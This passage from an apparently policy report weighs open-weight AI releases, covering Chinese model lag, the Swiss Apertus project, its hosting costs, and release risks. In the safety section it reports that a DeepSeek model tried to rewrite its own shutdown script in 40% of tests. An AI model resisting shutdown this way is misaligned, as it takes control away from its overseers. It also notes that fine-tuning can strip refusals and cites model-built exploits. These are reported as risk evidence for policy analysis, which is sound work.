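| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

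The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that anyone can read. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a public ranking for front-end coding, which led to the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the overall lag at four months or more, most likely six.

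It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A lag of half a year seems a fair summary. That lag hardly matters for translation or office work, but it might be very serious for a bank defending itself against an attacker with a newer model.

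### If the releases stop

In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had made the officials more protective of China's own. Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a decision to keep the models open. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two goals. In October, the government proposed new export controls. The Straits Times' columnist read them as a sign that officials were letting the releases continue but wanted it known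 that they could stop them.

The companies have started to limit releases on their own. DeepSeek published a risk policy on December 3 that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It could therefore approve a model for its own website without releasing the weights. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, announced its M4 model with some capabilities removed from the public version. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in a state newspaper, says that MiniMax will supply those capabilities only to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. Foreign users would be in much the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June.

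Existing copies would keep working but fall further behind. A model that is six months behind when releases stop would be 18 months behind a year later. Users could adapt it to new tasks and connect it to a search engine for current facts, but they could not rebuild it from scratch without the training data.

American open-weight models would be a weaker substitute for Chinese ones. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 141, and China's Kimi K2.6 scores 152. That 11-point gap is larger than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models. If Chinese competitors withdrew, American companies might publish stronger models, or they might see less need to publish any.

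### How the Swiss built Apertus

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the larger one took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about a 140th of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, the same number that the Indian start-up Sarvam received in subsidised compute.

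The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. Allowing for delays and breakdowns, the team thinks a repeat would need 4,096 chips for 90 days, or about $18 million. Many governments could afford that amount, although it excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

The Apertus team used only public data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when the pages had been copied before the owner objected. It also changed the training method so that the model skips some words when it learns from a passage, which makes it much less likely to repeat the passage exactly. The data covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. The weights, code, data recipes and intermediate versions are public. Apertus has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

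Its results are mixed. The table compares it with two open-weight models of similar size released in 2024, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The figures are percentages from the Apertus team's own tests.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics (Hendrycks MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
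| Common sense in several languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Data and methods must account for much of the gap between Apertus and the best open models, because a shortage of computing power does not explain it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Apertus used, yet Kimi K2.5 scores almost as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the competing models, unlike Apertus, had extra training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, says that fully open developers also have to give up some data, which reduces performance.

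Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026 and can read images, reason before it answers and handle much longer documents. The Zurich agency Liip found it better at following instructions but still behind commercial models at keeping to its sources, and had not yet used it for clients. A specialist at the Ticino company Artificialy estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, was more optimistic and told the Swiss IT company ti&m that fully open models were only a few months behind open-weight ones. The test results fit the two-year estimate better. Imanol Schlag, another project leader, says in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that Apertus is not meant to compete with companies' frontier models.

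It has found users anyway. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with it, so its migration office can avoid sending personal files to a commercial provider. The Federal Supreme Court is piloting it. Downloads passed six million by late October, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, but downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can download a model many times. In September, the project's community lead knew of at least 70 organisations running it.

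Apertus 2 is due in 2027 according to the official roadmap, although Jaggi had hoped for a new model towards the end of 2026. Other public institutions, including the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, AI Sweden and AI Singapore, also develop models. AI Singapore built a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on top of Apertus. The American nonprofit Ai2 makes OLMo, a fully open model that scores higher than Apertus on several English tests with fewer than half as many weights. But no public body controls Ai2, and Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* points out that the nonprofit depends on Google and Nvidia for computing power.

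For a government worried about being cut off, one large advantage of full openness over open weights alone is that others can continue a model's development if its makers stop. If the Swiss stopped work on Apertus, another country could take the published training recipe, add data and train a successor. DeepSeek's users could keep using its released models if the company stopped publishing, but they would lack the instructions for training a successor.

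### Who runs Apertus for the public

Most people cannot run a 70-billion-parameter model at home, because it needs at least two H100 GPUs at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit project, therefore offers Apertus through a free chat website and an API. Its software sends each question to a computer cluster in whichever country has capacity.

Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* says the project set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours for the launch month, on 20 clusters in at least five countries. This equals about 160 chips running continuously, and would cost about $230,000 a month at $2 per GPU-hour. A year at this rate would cost about a quarter as much as the main training run. This cost recurs and, unlike the cost of training, grows with the number of users.

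Donors cover much of it. Amazon's cloud business led the list of donors at launch, which also included smaller cloud companies and public computing centres in Switzerland, Singapore and Australia. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* lists advertising subsidies as another source of funding and government money as an intended one. The free service therefore depends on corporate goodwill about as much as NAIRR's donated credits do. Unlike with NAIRR, if the donors left, anyone could still take the weights and start another service. CSCS has already opened one for Swiss academics.

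Apertus is publicly owned, but the public has no vote on it. Researchers decide what it learns and when to release it, and its share of Switzerland's public computing power is debated. Users can contribute in a small way through Lumo, the Swiss company Proton's AI assistant, which passes on feedback they volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

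### The case against releasing weights

A company that hosts its own model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate filters on questions and answers, and can close the accounts of people who misuse it. If the company releases the weights, only the trained refusals come with them, and someone with modest skill can remove those refusals by training the model further.

According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Anyone running the downloaded weights gets the unfiltered behaviour unless they add their own filters.

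The developer of an open-weight model also cannot correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, add a filter and put it back on sale, but if DeepSeek published a safer version of a faulty model, the people it worried about most would keep the old one.

The best recent evidence of danger concerns cyberattacks. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. MiniMax says that in its own tests M4 broke published encryption schemes, found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked the company's own systems. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

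This evidence shows what the models can do, but not how much damage criminals have done with them or how much of that damage they could have done with a closed model and a stolen account.

### Research, resilience and delay

Supporters of release argue, with good reason, that open weights let researchers study a model without depending on its developer. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, without China's permission, whereas Anthropic could keep its latest model from Britain's institute in September. Scientists have published more than 100 papers based on Apertus. The developer of a closed model could give researchers special access, but it would choose which researchers and could withdraw access if it disliked their findings.

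Since the June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, governments have found resilience the most persuasive argument for such models. Antoine Bosselut, another Apertus leader, told Swiss radio and television that the makers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight. Open weights can also help defenders. The Decoder reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to defend itself against an attack in July 2026. *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) makes the same case for Apertus, but notes that criminals can use it too.

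An attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair them all. Defenders gain an advantage if someone gives them early access, so delay is a reasonable compromise. A developer could give a new model to software maintainers first, then sell API access with filters, and publish the weights once maintainers have fixed the worst flaws. The existing lag already works like a delay of about six months, though nobody planned it and no one is responsible for using the time well.

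DeepSeek has a related policy of comparing each new model with the strongest one already available for download and with leading closed models. If a new model can do no more than one that criminals already have, publishing it adds little danger. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of releases that each add little danger could lead to a model that the company would never have published in a single step.

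Delay also mainly harms people without other access. A research group that can buy Claude loses little by waiting six months for an open model, but a group in a country that American companies do not serve loses six months of work.

### Evidence that would justify keeping weights closed

A release does more harm than good if it adds more damage than benefit, compared with what people could have used instead.

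To estimate the damage from releasing a model's weights, a developer would need to know how much the model helps an attacker. Researchers could give one group the new model with its safeguards removed and another group the best tools already available, then compare their progress on a safe stand-in for a harmful task. A large difference would be a good reason not to publish. Investigators could also trace serious attacks to particular open models, although this is hard because a model running on a criminal's own computer leaves no account records. For cyberattacks, delaying the release would prevent real damage if attackers with open models regularly exploit flaws before most users can install the fix, and faster updates do not solve the problem.

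To estimate the benefit, the developer would need to know who relies on open weights and has no substitute. The 70 known users of Apertus are a starting point for this estimate, but nobody has a comparable list for DeepSeek or Kimi.

These measurements may not be enough for the worst harms. Suppose that publishing a model now instead of later brings $1 billion of benefits, and that a disaster such as an engineered epidemic would cost $1 trillion. Publishing now does more expected harm than good if it raises the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. No trial can measure an increase that small, and proof would come only after the disaster. So a model that gives substantial new help with biological weapons should stay closed even without evidence of misuse.

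Cyber risks leave more room to learn from experience, because companies can fix software and most attacks do limited damage. Current evidence supports publishing models that are no more capable than those already available, and delaying publication of models as strong as MiniMax says M4 is. It does not support keeping Apertus closed, because stronger models were already free to download before Apertus existed.
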